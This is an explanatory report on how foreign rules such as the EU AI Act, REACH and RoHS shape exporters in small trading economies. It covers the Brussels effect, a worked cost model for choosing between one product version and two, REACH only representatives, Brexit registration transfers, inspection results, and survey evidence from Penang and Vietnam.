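# How foreign AI regulation reaches firms and labs in small trading economies

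## How can a law made abroad bind a firm in a small trading economy?

An exporter has to follow the rules of the countries it sells to as well as those of its own. In a large economy this is usually a side issue, because most firms sell mainly at home. In a small one it can be the main issue, because the rules that shape a firm's products may come from a foreign parliament that its own country's voters don't elect. Lawyers and political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1990s, first for car exhausts, food and chemicals and later for personal data.

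The newest case is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which regulates most AI lightly and puts heavy obligations on a few classes of system. Some of those obligations fall on suppliers outside the EU. The Act is too recent to show how foreign firms will adapt to it, but REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has been in force since June 2007. REACH requires anyone who makes a substance in the EU or imports it there, at one tonne a year or more, to register it first. Under either law, a foreign producer can sell one compliant product everywhere, sell a compliant version in the EU and a different one elsewhere, or arrange its business so that the rule does not apply.

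### Small trading economies

Economists have no universally accepted definition of a small economy, as Escaith (2001) notes in *The Small Economies of Latin America and the Caribbean*. Theorists usually call an economy small if it is a price-taker, meaning that it cannot influence world prices. For regulatory purposes, a small trading economy is similarly a rule-taker. Its firms sell much of their output abroad, and its home market is too small for it to set the rules or to cover the cost of a separate version of a product.

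Population matters less by that test than one might expect. Vietnam has about 100 million people, yet the World Bank (2024) estimates that about half of its GDP and jobs depend, directly or indirectly, on exports. Jones, writing for the OECD, puts Vietnam's total trade (exports plus imports) at 184% of GDP in 2022, up from 19% in 1988, which makes it the most trade-dependent economy in Asia after Singapore. But it accounted for only 1.5% of world trade in 2023. Malaysia's trade came to 132% of GDP in 2023, according to the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade Indicators*. Neither country is tiny, but both depend on exports and take their rules from larger markets, so they serve as examples here.

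Ratios can exceed 100% because trade statistics count a part when it arrives and again when it leaves inside a finished product. They therefore overstate how much value the country adds. They also reflect how much of its work is part of global supply chains, where a foreign lead firm often decides what the product must contain.

### Four routes

The most obvious route is direct application, where the legislature writes the law to cover suppliers outside its territory. The AI Act does this in part. Almada (2025) explains in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that it applies to suppliers anywhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. Bradford (2014) gives an older example in *Exporting Standards*. When the EU extended its emissions trading scheme to aviation, an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole flight, although by one calculation only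 9% of the emissions arose in EU airspace. The EU later suspended the scheme for intercontinental flights after other governments objected, so a law can cover more than the legislature is able to enforce. The surest way to enforce a law against a firm with no European assets is to keep its product out, so such laws often place duties on somebody inside the border, such as the importer under REACH.

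A customer can also bring the rule in by contract. A workshop in Penang that has never shipped anything to Europe may sell parts to a company that does, and that company may write the European requirement into its purchase terms. If the workshop ignores the requirement, it loses the order. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, cite many studies in which exports to countries with many adopters of a voluntary code, such as the environmental management standard ISO 14001, raised adoption of the same code in the exporting country. They also caution that private environmental codes typically do little or nothing to improve participants' environmental performance, so a contract can spread certification without changing what firms do. Foreign owners can have a similar effect to customers, because a multinational that has already designed a product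 for a strict market often finds it cheaper to transfer that design to its subsidiaries than to create another.

A foreign rule sometimes reaches a firm through a product it buys, without anyone asking the firm to comply. Bradford reports that Dow Chemical announced that all of its production would be consistent with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold, and that cosmetics makers such as Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated their whole ranges. A buyer of Dow's chemicals in Ho Chi Minh City then gets chemicals consistent with REACH without requesting them. In AI, this would probably happen through foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms adapt into their own products. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that EU rules could affect even an industry with purely local customers if it builds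 on models from multinational companies that have to alter those models for Europe.

Finally, the home government can copy the foreign rule. Germany was the leading buyer of Indian leather goods when it restricted certain chemicals in them, and the Indian government responded with a law banning the import and production of the chemicals on the German list. Perkins and Neumayer cite this as a case of export pressure leading to domestic law. A copied rule binds more firms than a contract does, because it also covers tanneries that sell only within India.

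A foreign law can reach one firm by several of these routes at once, and the route determines who can punish the firm for breaking the rules. A foreign regulator can if the law applies directly, a customer can if a contract requires compliance, and the firm's own government can if it has copied the law. If the firm buys a product already built to the foreign rules, nobody needs to enforce them against the firm, because it has no other version to use.

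### De facto and de jure

The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is usually called the Brussels effect, a term from Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The effect is de facto when firms choose to follow EU rules for what they sell elsewhere, though no law there requires it. It is de jure when other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Many writers use the term more loosely. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes four "Brussels effects", including direct application abroad and the adoption of EU standards in international agreements, and Siegmann and Anderljung use the term for any diffusion of EU regulation.

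The narrow sense of "Brussels effect" is more useful for a study of exporters because it separates compliance from diffusion. A Vietnamese company that follows EU rules for goods it ships to Rotterdam is meeting the conditions for selling there. The Brussels effect, in this sense, occurs only when the company also applies those rules to goods it ships to Jakarta.

### From the California effect to Bradford's five conditions

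The idea is older than the term "Brussels effect". In the 1990s critics of globalisation feared a "race to the bottom", in which countries would weaken their rules to attract investment. Their model was American company law, under which a company may register in any state and do business in all of them. States competed to offer managers lenient rules, and Delaware won. In *Trading Up* (1995) the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade could instead lead countries to tighten their rules. He called this the "California effect", after the state whose strict car-emission rules other states came to adopt.

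Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, explain that firms must adapt their exports to the rules of any large, rich and strictly regulated market they want to sell in. These exporters then gain if their home country adopts the same rules, because they can make more uniform products at larger scale and because domestic rivals that never exported have not prepared for the rules. Exporters therefore lobby for strictness at home, sometimes alongside environmental groups. Vogel and Kagan also report two limits that the political scientist Miles Kahler found in the argument. It holds only if the large market prefers strict rules, which is less often true in finance than in consumer safety, and if the extra cost of producing to the strict standard does not outweigh the savings from using one standard everywhere.

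Perkins and Neumayer used car emission standards to test whether the California effect reaches developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and components to markets with strict emission rules tended to have stricter rules themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. Earlier studies had given mixed results, partly because they lumped together trade in all goods with all partners. The new finding is only an association, and Perkins and Neumayer chose cars because car manufacturers have unusually strong reasons to standardise. It is therefore better evidence that the California effect exists than that it is common.

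Bradford kept Vogel's mechanism and asked when it should operate. She named five conditions.

A foreign law's influence on an exporter depends first on the size of that foreign market relative to the exporter's other markets. An EU directive on scrapping cars and on the heavy metals in them had almost no influence on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with many European customers adapted. Firms in small trading economies resemble the Korean carmakers because their home market cannot absorb what they fail to sell abroad.

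Market size does little without regulatory capacity, meaning officials with the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to shut out firms that break them. The jurisdiction must also want strict standards, because a firm that adopts a single standard has to pick the strictest one to satisfy every jurisdiction. Almada doubts that the AI Act is always stricter than what other countries might adopt, and if it isn't, complying with it would not settle a firm's obligations elsewhere. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds the Act's provisions largely procedural and open-ended, whereas a world standard ought to be clear.

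The fourth condition is that the rule applies to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that cannot easily move out of its reach. European consumers will not emigrate just because a rule makes shampoo more expensive, so companies that want to sell to them have to follow it. Capital can move more easily, since a company can incorporate elsewhere and a shipowner can register ships in another country.

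These four conditions are enough to make a foreign firm comply on its European sales, but only the fifth, non-divisibility, explains why it would apply the same standard elsewhere. A firm's production is non-divisible when keeping different standards for different markets is impossible or too expensive. The obstacle may be legal, as when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001. American authorities had cleared the merger, but two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The obstacle may also be technical, as when an internet company struggles to separate European data from the rest. Most often it is economic. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for home and conventional ones for Europe, but they would need separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping containers, and some have chosen to grow only varieties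 that the EU approves. Where separation is cheap, firms follow a market's rules only in that market. Carmakers fit different technology for different emission rules, and film distributors used region codes to sell different DVDs in different regions.

Much of Bradford's evidence consists of examples like these, and examples tend to favour famous companies. Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* examined privacy, a field where many took the effect for granted after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply in 2018. The study tracked the privacy policies of around 700 online services over two years and found that most American services promised EU users better protection than American users. Google and Facebook announced GDPR-style changes for everyone, but Frankenreiter described them as outliers in a summary for ProMarket. The study measured what policies promised,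 not what companies did, and software may be easier to vary between markets than cars or chemicals. Still, the findings are a strong reason not to infer a general rule from two companies.

Cost only partly explains why some firms extend European-style protection to everyone. Besides the giants, dating services and adult sites were especially likely to do so, probably because their customers care about privacy wherever they live. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, also accepts that some firms could split their products but choose not to, to protect their reputation.

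### One version, two versions or none

For an individual firm, the question of divisibility comes down to a short calculation. Take a firm that has already decided to keep selling in Europe. Let v be the extra cost per unit of the compliant product compared with the ordinary one, q the number of units the firm sells outside the regulated market, and F the yearly cost of a second line: separate tanks or storage, cleaning between batches, extra stock and paperwork, or, for software, a second system to maintain. If the firm sells the compliant product everywhere, it spends v × q a year more than it has to. If it splits, it spends F. A single version pays when

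v × q < F.

The formula leaves out the initial cost of compliance because the firm pays it either way. It simplifies an inequality in Siegmann and Anderljung, who use theirs to predict a single version for some AI systems that the Act treats as high-risk. Their inequality also counts any revenue the firm gains or loses because foreign buyers like or dislike the compliant product, which can be included in v, and the cost of meeting other countries' own rules for the ordinary product, which can be included in F.

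In an invented example, the compliant version of a chemical costs 40 euros a tonne more to make, and a second production line for the non-compliant version costs 50,000 euros a year. A firm that sells 700 tonnes outside Europe would spend an extra 28,000 euros a year making those tonnes compliant, so it keeps one line. A firm that sells 2,700 tonnes outside Europe would spend an extra 108,000 euros, so it runs two. The two options cost the same at 1,250 tonnes.

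Smaller firms are therefore likely to split production less, but they don't gain by it. The firm with 700 tonnes pays an extra 40 euros on every tonne it sells outside Europe, while its larger rival spreads the cost of a second line over 2,700 tonnes and pays about 18.50 euros a tonne. In Jakarta or Lagos, where buyers may not care about European rules, the small firm's costs are more than 20 euros a tonne higher than its rival's.

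"Smaller" here refers to sales outside the regulated market, so a big producer that ships nearly everything to Europe has a low q and should behave like a small one. F also varies between plants. A plant that already mixes to order in small batches can add another recipe for little money, so it may split production at volumes where a continuous plant would not.

Customers' tastes can reverse the result. If buyers outside Europe will pay 25 euros a tonne more for the compliant product, perhaps because they see compliance as a sign of quality, v falls to 15 and the larger firm's bill drops to 40,500 euros, so it keeps one line. If they think the new recipe works worse and will pay 40 euros a tonne less, v rises to 80 and the smaller firm's bill becomes 56,000 euros, so it also has reason to split.

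The firm can also leave the regulated market. Siegmann and Anderljung treat this decision as coming before the choice between one product line and two, but they note that in reality firms make both at once, because the number of lines affects whether staying is profitable. Suppose a firm sells 500 tonnes in Europe at a margin of 200 euros a tonne, and compliance brings a fixed cost of 60,000 euros a year for tests, registration and advice. After the extra 40 euros a tonne, its European sales earn 80,000 euros, which covers the fixed cost and leaves a profit of 20,000. But if the firm also sells 700 tonnes elsewhere and cannot afford a second line, staying in Europe adds 28,000 euros to the cost of those other sales. The firm would be 8,000 euros a year better off without its European customers, even if it found no one to replace them. With only 400 tonnes of other sales, the added cost would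 be 16,000 euros, and it would stay.

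## How did chemical producers outside the EU keep their access under REACH?

REACH allows only people and companies based in the EU to register a substance, so a chemical producer outside the EU cannot register its own. A factory in Basel or Penang can keep its EU customers only if someone in the EU registers the substance.

Many foreign producers solved this by hiring that somebody. ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 3* (2015), a report on inspections that national authorities carried out together, counted 10,620 companies with full registrations in June 2015, eight years after REACH took effect. About 30% of them acted as only representatives, the EU-based stand-ins that foreign producers appoint. (ECHA is the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki, which keeps the register.)

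### No data, no market

Article 5 of REACH, titled "No data, no market", sets out the duty to register. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains that the one-tonne threshold for registration applies to each manufacturer or importer separately. An importer that buys 600 kilograms of a solvent from Japan and another 600 from Brazil crosses the threshold, but two importers that buy 600 kilograms each do not, even if both buy from the same factory.

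Companies register substances, not the mixtures that contain them. A firm that imports 20 tonnes of paint a year, of which 10% is pigment and 2% is an additive, must register the pigment (two tonnes) but not the additive (400 kilograms). A firm must register a substance in finished objects such as furniture only if the objects contain more than a tonne of it a year in total and release it in normal use. Polymers, waste and substances in food or medicines are exempt.

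The importer is the company responsible for bringing the goods into the EU, which may not be the company that receives them. In ECHA's example, a firm in one EU country orders eight tonnes from a distributor in another. The distributor buys from a producer outside the EU, which ships directly to the firm. The distributor has to register because it chose the foreign source.

A registration is a file of data on a substance's physical and chemical properties and its effects on people and the environment. The list of required data gets longer at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The increase at 10 tonnes is large. According to the European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020), the registrant must then also supply data on reproductive toxicity and a chemical safety report, which assesses the hazards and describes how users can handle the substance safely.

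Companies that register the same substance have to file together. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the common data and the others join its submission, which saves money and reduces animal testing. A company may file its own data instead if sharing would be disproportionately expensive or reveal confidential business information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies. A latecomer normally buys a letter of access, which lets it rely on studies that others paid for but usually does not include copies of them.

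Each registrant also pays a fee to ECHA. The amounts below, in euros, come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008), as in force since 5 November 2025. They apply to companies that file jointly; a company that files alone pays about a third more.

| Tonnes a year | Large firm | Medium | Small | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, complete basic data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
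| 1 to 10, reduced data | 1,558 | 848 | 457 | 65 |
| 10 to 100 | 4,190 | 2,279 | 1,227 | 175 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11,204 | 6,094 | 3,282 | 469 |
| Over 1,000 | 30,202 | 16,428 | 8,846 | 1,264 |

ECHA currently checks a firm's size after the firm has registered. From 5 February 2027, firms that want the discount for smaller firms will have to apply for a size check at least two months before they file, according to Mondaq's *European Commission changes to SME verification coming in 2027*.

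### Importer or subsidiary

A foreign producer can leave registration to the customers who import its chemicals, since they have the duty to register and bear the risk of penalties. The producer has no duties of its own under REACH, and the Chemical Industries Association's *Non-EU Chemical Suppliers* points out that European authorities cannot penalise it.

Leaving registration to the importer is the least work for the producer, but it has drawbacks. The importer of a mixture needs to know which substances are in it and at what concentrations, so a paint maker may have to show its recipe to a customer that also buys from its rivals. A British industry association suggests using a neutral trustee or a formal agreement on how the customer may use the information. The importer also gains bargaining power, because its registration covers the substance from every foreign source and it can replace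 the producer at any time. The producer, meanwhile, cannot ship a tonne or more a year to a new customer until that customer has registered as well.

A producer can also open an EU subsidiary to import its chemicals. The subsidiary must be a separate legal person, which a branch office is not, and must take real responsibility for the import. ECHA does not treat a sales agency as an importer if the agency only passes on orders and never owns the goods. According to vLex's *REACH Update*, a legal note for multinational groups, one EU company can register for all of a group's foreign affiliates, including those that only trade. A multinational may already have such a company, but a forty-person firm in a small trading economy would have to set up and staff one.

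The producer can stop selling to the EU as well, or it can keep each importer below one tonne a year.

### The only representative

Under Article 8 of REACH, a firm outside the EU that makes a substance, blends a mixture or produces an article may also appoint one EU-based person or company to take over its importers' duties. A foreign distributor may not, so if a trader in Malaysia buys a solvent from a factory in Thailand, only the factory can appoint a representative. That representative can cover solvent that reaches Europe through the trader, provided nobody changes the substance on the way. This helps small producers that have no direct customers in Europe.

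A producer may have only one representative, called an "only representative", for each substance. These representatives need practical experience in handling chemicals, and many are consultancies with long client lists. Among the companies that inspectors visited in 2014, ECHA found that only representatives held 47 registrations each on average, against 18 for manufacturers and 10 for importers.

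The representative is fully liable for meeting all of an importer's obligations. It registers the substance, keeps a current list of the importers and the tonnage each one imports, and tracks which of them have the latest safety data sheet. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Only Representatives (ORs)* also includes among these obligations the REACH rules on authorisation and restriction, which govern the most dangerous substances. The representative has more responsibility than the AI Act's authorised representative, whose main tasks are to hold documents and deal with the authorities.

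A producer that appoints a representative has to tell its importers. REACH then treats them as downstream users, meaning firms that use a substance somebody else has registered, so they don't have to register that producer's goods. The exemption covers only that producer's goods. In an example in ECHA's guidance, an importer buys five tonnes of a substance from a producer with a representative and three tonnes from a producer without one, so it has to register the three. It must also keep records so that inspectors can tell which registration covers which tonnes.

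The registration is in the representative's name, although the producer should expect to pay for all of it. This is the weak point for the producer, because its access to Europe depends on a registration another company holds. The Chemical Industries Association's *Only Representatives* explains that a producer needs its old representative's agreement to change to a new one, because the transfer starts from the old one's account in ECHA's online system. The new representative then updates the file and pays a fee, currently 1,949 euros, or 82 euros if the producer is a micro enterprise. ECHA recommends that the first contract include terms for such a change. Without them, a producer that falls out with its representative might have to register again.

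In return, the producer gets some protection for its trade secrets, because it can give its recipe to the representative instead of to every customer. *EU REACH*, the British Department for Business and Trade's advice to exporters, lists confidentiality as a reason to appoint a representative. The protection is partial, because the importer of a mixture still has to know how much of each substance the representative's registration covers. A representative may also work for competing producers, but it has to file a separate registration for each one from a separate account, which keeps their files apart. Since 14 October 2022, it has also had to tell ECHA which producer each account stands for, as ECHA's *Only representatives* (2022) explains.

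Having a representative also makes it easier for a producer to change customers. When importers register for themselves, a new buyer of a tonne or more needs its own registration before the first shipment. When a representative has registered, it only has to add the new buyer to its list, as long as the total stays in the same tonnage band. This gives the producer about the same freedom to switch trading partners that a registered importer has. The International Trade Administration's *EU REACH* reports that many American companies prefer a representative to relying on their European customers, and this freedom may be part of the reason.

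### Twelve tonnes from Switzerland

Suppose a Swiss firm makes a substance and sells 12 tonnes of it a year in the EU, through four importers that take three tonnes each. Without a representative, each importer registers its own three tonnes, in the band from 1 to 10 tonnes. None of them needs a chemical safety report, and none pays a fee if it files the complete basic data.

A representative files one registration, but it covers all 12 tonnes and so falls in the band from 10 to 100 tonnes. The fee is 4,190 euros if the Swiss firm is large and 1,227 euros if it is small, because ECHA bases the fee on the size of the producer, not the representative. The file must now contain the longer set of data and the safety report.

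Whether one heavy registration costs less than four light ones depends mostly on whether other companies have already registered the substance above ten tonnes. If they have, the studies exist and the representative buys a letter of access to them. The Swiss firm then saves money if that letter, the fee and the representative's own charges come to less than four letters for the light band. If nobody has, which is quite likely for a low-volume chemical, the Swiss firm may have to commission the extra tests itself. According to the European Commission, by the end of 2019 companies had registered 9,264 substances in the light band with complete basic data, and 5,744 of those (62%) in that band only.

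Small changes to the numbers alter the answer. With three importers and nine tonnes, the representative's registration stays in the light band, and one registration replaces three without requiring more data. With five importers and 15 tonnes, the representative is in the same band as with four, but importers registering for themselves would need a fifth registration. ECHA ties the tonnage that a representative registers to its contract with the producer, which seems to leave room for a mixed arrangement. The representative would cover nine tonnes for three of the four importers, and the fourth would register its own three. Both registrations would then be in the light band, though the fourth importer would have to do work that the other three avoid.

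An importer that already brings in eight tonnes of a substance from Japan has a registration that also covers the same substance from Switzerland. But adding three tonnes from Switzerland raises its total to 11 and puts it in a higher tonnage band, where it must submit more data and, if it is a large firm, pay a fee of 2,630 euros for the change. If the Swiss producer has a representative, those three tonnes don't count towards the importer's total, so a producer can use a representative as a selling point with customers close to a threshold.

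### Norway, Switzerland and Britain

The Swiss firm needs a representative because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area, where REACH applies. The area consists of the EU's 27 members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Under REACH, a German company is therefore importing a chemical if it buys it from Switzerland but not if it buys it from Norway.

The Norwegian producer registers its own substance and holds its own number, so it avoids the risk of depending on a representative. However, REACH is domestic law in Norway, and a manufacturer inside the area has to register everything it makes at a tonne a year or more, including what it exports to other continents. If the Norwegian and Swiss firms each sell 12 tonnes a year in the EU and 500 tonnes in Asia, the Norwegian firm registers 512 tonnes. That puts it in the band from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, so it must provide that band's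 tests and pay a fee of up to 11,204 euros. The Swiss firm's representative registers only the 12 tonnes sold in the EU.

When the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020, REACH stopped applying in Great Britain but continued to apply in Northern Ireland. Registrations held by British factories lost their legal effect because a registrant has to be based in the EU. The European Commission's *Notice to stakeholders* applied the same rule to British "only representatives", the agents that register substances for producers outside the EU. A Japanese or Swiss producer represented by a London consultancy therefore needed a new representative too, even though its own country's relationship with the EU had not changed.

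ECHA let British companies transfer their registrations instead of starting again. Each company picked a successor in the EU, the rest of the European Economic Area or Northern Ireland, such as a sister company, a customer or an only representative. It opened the transfer in ECHA's online system before the end of 2020, and the successor had to accept it. In *How to transfer UK REACH registrations*, ECHA told companies that they could split their registrations among several successors, and advised lead registrants that did not intend to transfer to hand the lead role to another company in the group first.

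About 80% of the 2,140 British registrants had started or completed transferring their registrations by the deadline, CosmeticOBS reported, and successors had until 31 March 2021 to accept. In the final count, 2,964 registrations had not been transferred and ECHA marked them as revoked, according to the Debrecen Sun's *Companies must review registrations transferred from the UK* (2021). They made up about 3% of all REACH registrations.

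The count of revoked registrations probably overstates the loss of trade. For 268 substances, a British company had been the only registrant and did not pass the registration on, so the substance dropped off the register. Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *2900 UK REACH registrations revoked* put this at about 1% of registered substances and noted that about 60% of them were registered only as intermediates, chemicals that a factory turns into something else. Some owners may also have stopped selling the substance years before. The figures don't show how much British exporters paid to keep the remaining registrations, but they suggest that a producer can lose its standing overnight without any change to its factory or product, and that most firms in that position will find someone in the EU to hold their registrations.

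### What inspectors found

Appointing an only representative did not guarantee compliance. ECHA's 2015 report draws on inspections of 1,169 companies and 5,746 substances in 28 countries in 2013 and 2014. Inspectors found 34% of the only representatives in breach of their duties, compared with 15% of importers and 6% of manufacturers.

In the second year, inspectors started with importers that said a representative covered them, then had colleagues, often in another country, visit the representative. They followed up 104 representatives this way and found at least one breach at 33 (32%). The most common mismatch was that the company the importer had named was not the representative (23% of mismatches recorded), followed by representatives that did not know the importer (21%) and representatives that did not exist (10%). In only 5% of mismatches had the representative failed to register or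 pre-register the substance.

The comparison with importers makes representatives look worse than it should. Representatives have extra duties, such as keeping the customer list, and therefore more ways to fail. When inspectors checked those duties, the number of representatives found in breach rose from 16 to 33. Inspectors also chose their targets from customs data rather than at random. Some of the mismatches appear to come from false or outdated claims by an importer or a producer, so they are weak evidence about the typical representative. Still, a third is a high share for a system that so many foreign producers rely on, and ECHA concluded that representatives were a group at particular risk.

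An importer is exempt from registering only while the producer's representative meets the conditions of Article 8. If the representative fails to meet them, an importer that has acted in good faith may find that its goods are illegal. Article 8 adds to this risk because it requires the producer to tell importers that a representative exists, but not to name it, and doesn't require the representative to confirm which tonnes it covers. The inspectors therefore asked the Commission to change the article so that importers would be exempt only if they held the representative's written confirmation of their annual tonnage. They also wanted representatives to list the importers they cover in the registration file. The 2022 rule requires representatives to name the producer, which helps inspectors but doesn't identify the importers.

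The authorities were lenient in most cases. Across all the companies in breach, not only the representatives, inspectors gave advice in 69% of cases, imposed fines in 10% and filed criminal complaints in 7%.

A later project, REF-12, suggests that imports remain a weak spot. Vera Koester, in *EU Inspections Reveal Widespread Non-Compliance in Imports*, reports that it involved 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. According to the compliance firm 3E, inspectors found registration breaches for 7% of substances imported on their own and 32% of those imported in mixtures. These figures don't separate imports by who registered them, so they cannot show whether representatives have improved. The higher rate for mixtures is consistent with importers often not knowing exactly what they are buying, a problem that a careful representative could solve.

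Article 8 is unlikely to change soon. The Commission began planning a major revision of REACH in 2020, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft laws before publication, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Commission's reason was that industry needed certainty and predictability, according to Ranger's *EU REACH regulation* (2026). In June 2026 *REACH revision abandoned*, a notice from pinfa, an association of flame-retardant makers, described the revision as postponed indefinitely. Roswall did speak of better enforcement on imports and of simplifying REACH through comitology, which lets the Commission and member states make smaller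 changes without Parliament. The duty to name the producer came from a Commission amendment to the annexes of REACH, so what representatives must file could change again without a new law.

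## Did exporters change everything they made or run a separate line for Europe?

Registration under REACH does not change the product. A Thai factory ships the same registered solvent to Rotterdam and Jakarta, and the registration covers only the tonnes that go to Rotterdam. The producer pays for a file it needs only in Europe, so it has nothing to carry over to its other markets. Registrations held by "only representatives" are therefore good evidence that foreign producers kept their access to the EU, but they don't show what those producers sell elsewhere.

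Rules on what a product may contain are different, because the factory has to change the product. Since July 2006, RoHS has limited lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two groups of flame retardants in electrical and electronic equipment. If one part exceeds the limit, the whole product fails, so a television maker needs compliant solder, plastic and cable from every supplier. REACH also restricts some substances in products outright, and ECHA keeps a growing list of "substances of very high concern". If a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight, its supplier has to tell business customers and, in some cases, ECHA must be notified. This is formally a paperwork requirement, but a buyer may well prefer a part without the substance to one that comes with a warning.

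A factory that has switched to lead-free solder for its European customers has to decide whether to use it in the products it sells elsewhere.

### Two surveys

The best evidence on this decision comes from the Institute of Developing Economies, part of the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO). Its researchers surveyed firms in Vietnam in 2011 and 2012, in the Malaysian state of Penang in 2012 and 2013, and in Japan in 2013.

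Michida, Ueki and Nabeshima describe the Penang survey in *Impact of product-related environmental regulations in Asia* (2014). They picked 732 firms from the state's industrial census, posted them a questionnaire, followed up by phone and got 374 replies, a response rate of 51%. About 73% of these firms had only local owners, 19% had only foreign owners, and 69% exported. Europe was a minor market for most of them. Of the 296 firms that named their largest market, 102 named Malaysia, 68 the rest of Southeast Asia and 19 the EU. Only 18 of the 374 made chemicals. Most of the others worked in metal, plastics, electronics or food, so REACH concerned them mainly through the materials they bought.

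In Vietnam, the national chamber of commerce ran the survey, sending the questionnaire to 11,978 firms and receiving 1,055 replies, or 8.8% (Otsuki, Honda and colleagues, 2015, *Effects of RoHS and REACH regulations on firm-level production and export*). The low response rate makes these answers less reliable than Penang's, since firms that had dealt with chemical rules had more reason to reply.

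The table compares the main answers. Most of the Vietnamese figures come from IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Chemical-related PRERs on Firms in Vietnam*, where PRER means a product-related environmental regulation, such as RoHS. The shares of Vietnamese firms that had met each law come from Otsuki and colleagues.

| | Penang | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that replied | 374 of 732 | 1,055 of about 12,000 |
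| Had met RoHS | 121 of 141 (86%) | 88% |
| Had met REACH | 87 of 117 (74%) | 87% |
| Changed materials to comply | 43.9% | 29% |
| Use different materials for different markets | 27.4% | 51% |
| Changed export markets because of the rules | 1.8% | 4% |
| Had products rejected over chemicals | 9.2% | 5% |

The percentages cover only the firms that answered each question, which matters most for the two rows on compliance. In Penang, 18 of the 141 firms that answered about RoHS called it irrelevant and only two had decided not to try, so almost all the firms that considered it relevant had complied. But 233 firms gave no answer. Some made food, which RoHS does not cover, and others may never have heard of the directive. Otsuki and colleagues counted firms that gave no answer as non-compliant, which put RoHS compliance at only 34% among the Malaysian firms and 9% among the Vietnamese ones. The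 estimate for Vietnam is therefore either 88% or 9%, depending on how one treats the firms that did not answer.

Very few firms said that they had changed markets. In Penang, four out of 226 had done so because they found chemical rules hard to meet. Michida and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the fear that such rules act as trade barriers. However, they suspect that the number is low because firms already selling to regulated markets had built up the skills to comply, and that newcomers would find entry harder. The survey also took place six years after RoHS came into force, so it missed any firm that had already closed after losing its European customers.

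Most firms that stayed had to take some action. In Penang, the most common measure was sending products for testing (45% of firms), followed by changing the production process (30%). About 14% invested in a new production facility. Of the firms that answered a question about substitutes, 27% had difficulty finding replacement materials. The share was 42% among foreign-owned firms.

### Different recipes for different markets

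In Penang, 57 of 208 firms said they changed the chemicals in their products depending on the destination. Michida and colleagues asked because several firms had told them of factories with different production lines for regulated and less regulated markets. Those accounts are almost all the direct evidence for separate lines. The survey question was about chemicals, and a factory can make both versions on one line if it cleans the equipment between batches. So the surveys show that many firms sell different versions in different markets, but how those firms organise their factories is largely unknown.

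The 27.4% figure is only a rough measure of how many firms make different versions for different countries. About 18% of the firms that answered the questions on regulation sold only in Malaysia, so they could not vary their products by country. Excluding them raises the share to about a third. Firms that answered "no" do not necessarily apply European limits everywhere. Some may use one recipe because none of their customers are in a strict market.

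Some of the firms that said "yes" probably had other reasons to vary their materials. Seven of the 57 made food or drink, where pesticide rules and tastes differ between countries. Clothing may explain part of Vietnam's much higher figure of 51%. The data that Otsuki and colleagues analysed included 93 Vietnamese clothing makers and only six Malaysian ones, and a clothing factory uses whatever fabric the order specifies, whether or not a law requires it. *Impact of Chemical-related PRERs on Firms in Malaysia* (Michida and Nabeshima, 2013) describes the results from the two countries as similar. The shares of firms that changed markets are similar, but the share that used different materials is nearly twice as high in Vietnam as in Malaysia.

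In Penang, 26% of local firms and 30% of foreign-owned firms varied their chemicals by market. This was more common among makers of rubber and plastic goods (12 of 38) and of computers and electronics (10 of 28) than among chemical producers (2 of 12) or paper and printing firms (none of 11).

If a firm splits its production, buyers in less regulated countries may get the cheaper and less safe version. Michida and colleagues warn that such countries could become pollution havens, a term usually used for places that attract dirty factories but used here for places that receive dirty goods. They add that looser rules are not always a failure, since countries differ in climate, habits and how people use products. These differences justify looser rules only where a government has weighed the risks, and Michida and colleagues accept that some governments lack the capacity to do so.

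### Eleven factories in Vietnam

Interviews give a better idea of why firms make one version of a product or two. For *Role of Supply Chains in Adopting Product Related Environmental Regulations*, Michida and Nabeshima (2012) visited eleven firms in Vietnam in 2011, four Vietnamese and seven foreign-owned, and identified them only by letters.

Five of the eleven firms applied the strictest standard to everything they made. Firm B, a Vietnamese metalware maker with 2,800 workers, began managing chemicals to win a big furniture retailer as a customer. Its other customers asked for less, but it made all its goods to the strictest standard because a single standard was easier to manage and kept anyone from shipping the wrong goods by accident. Firm G, a large electronics company that assembles in Vietnam for export, based its worldwide purchasing standard on the strictest rules of its main markets.

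At Firm E, the Brussels effect occurred with RoHS but not with REACH. The firm assembled televisions and monitors, sold about 90% of them in Vietnam and shipped the rest to the Philippines and other Southeast Asian countries. Its parent company had adopted RoHS for its operations worldwide in 2005, so even the televisions for the Philippines complied. Firm E had done nothing about REACH, partly because none of its products or parts went to the EU.

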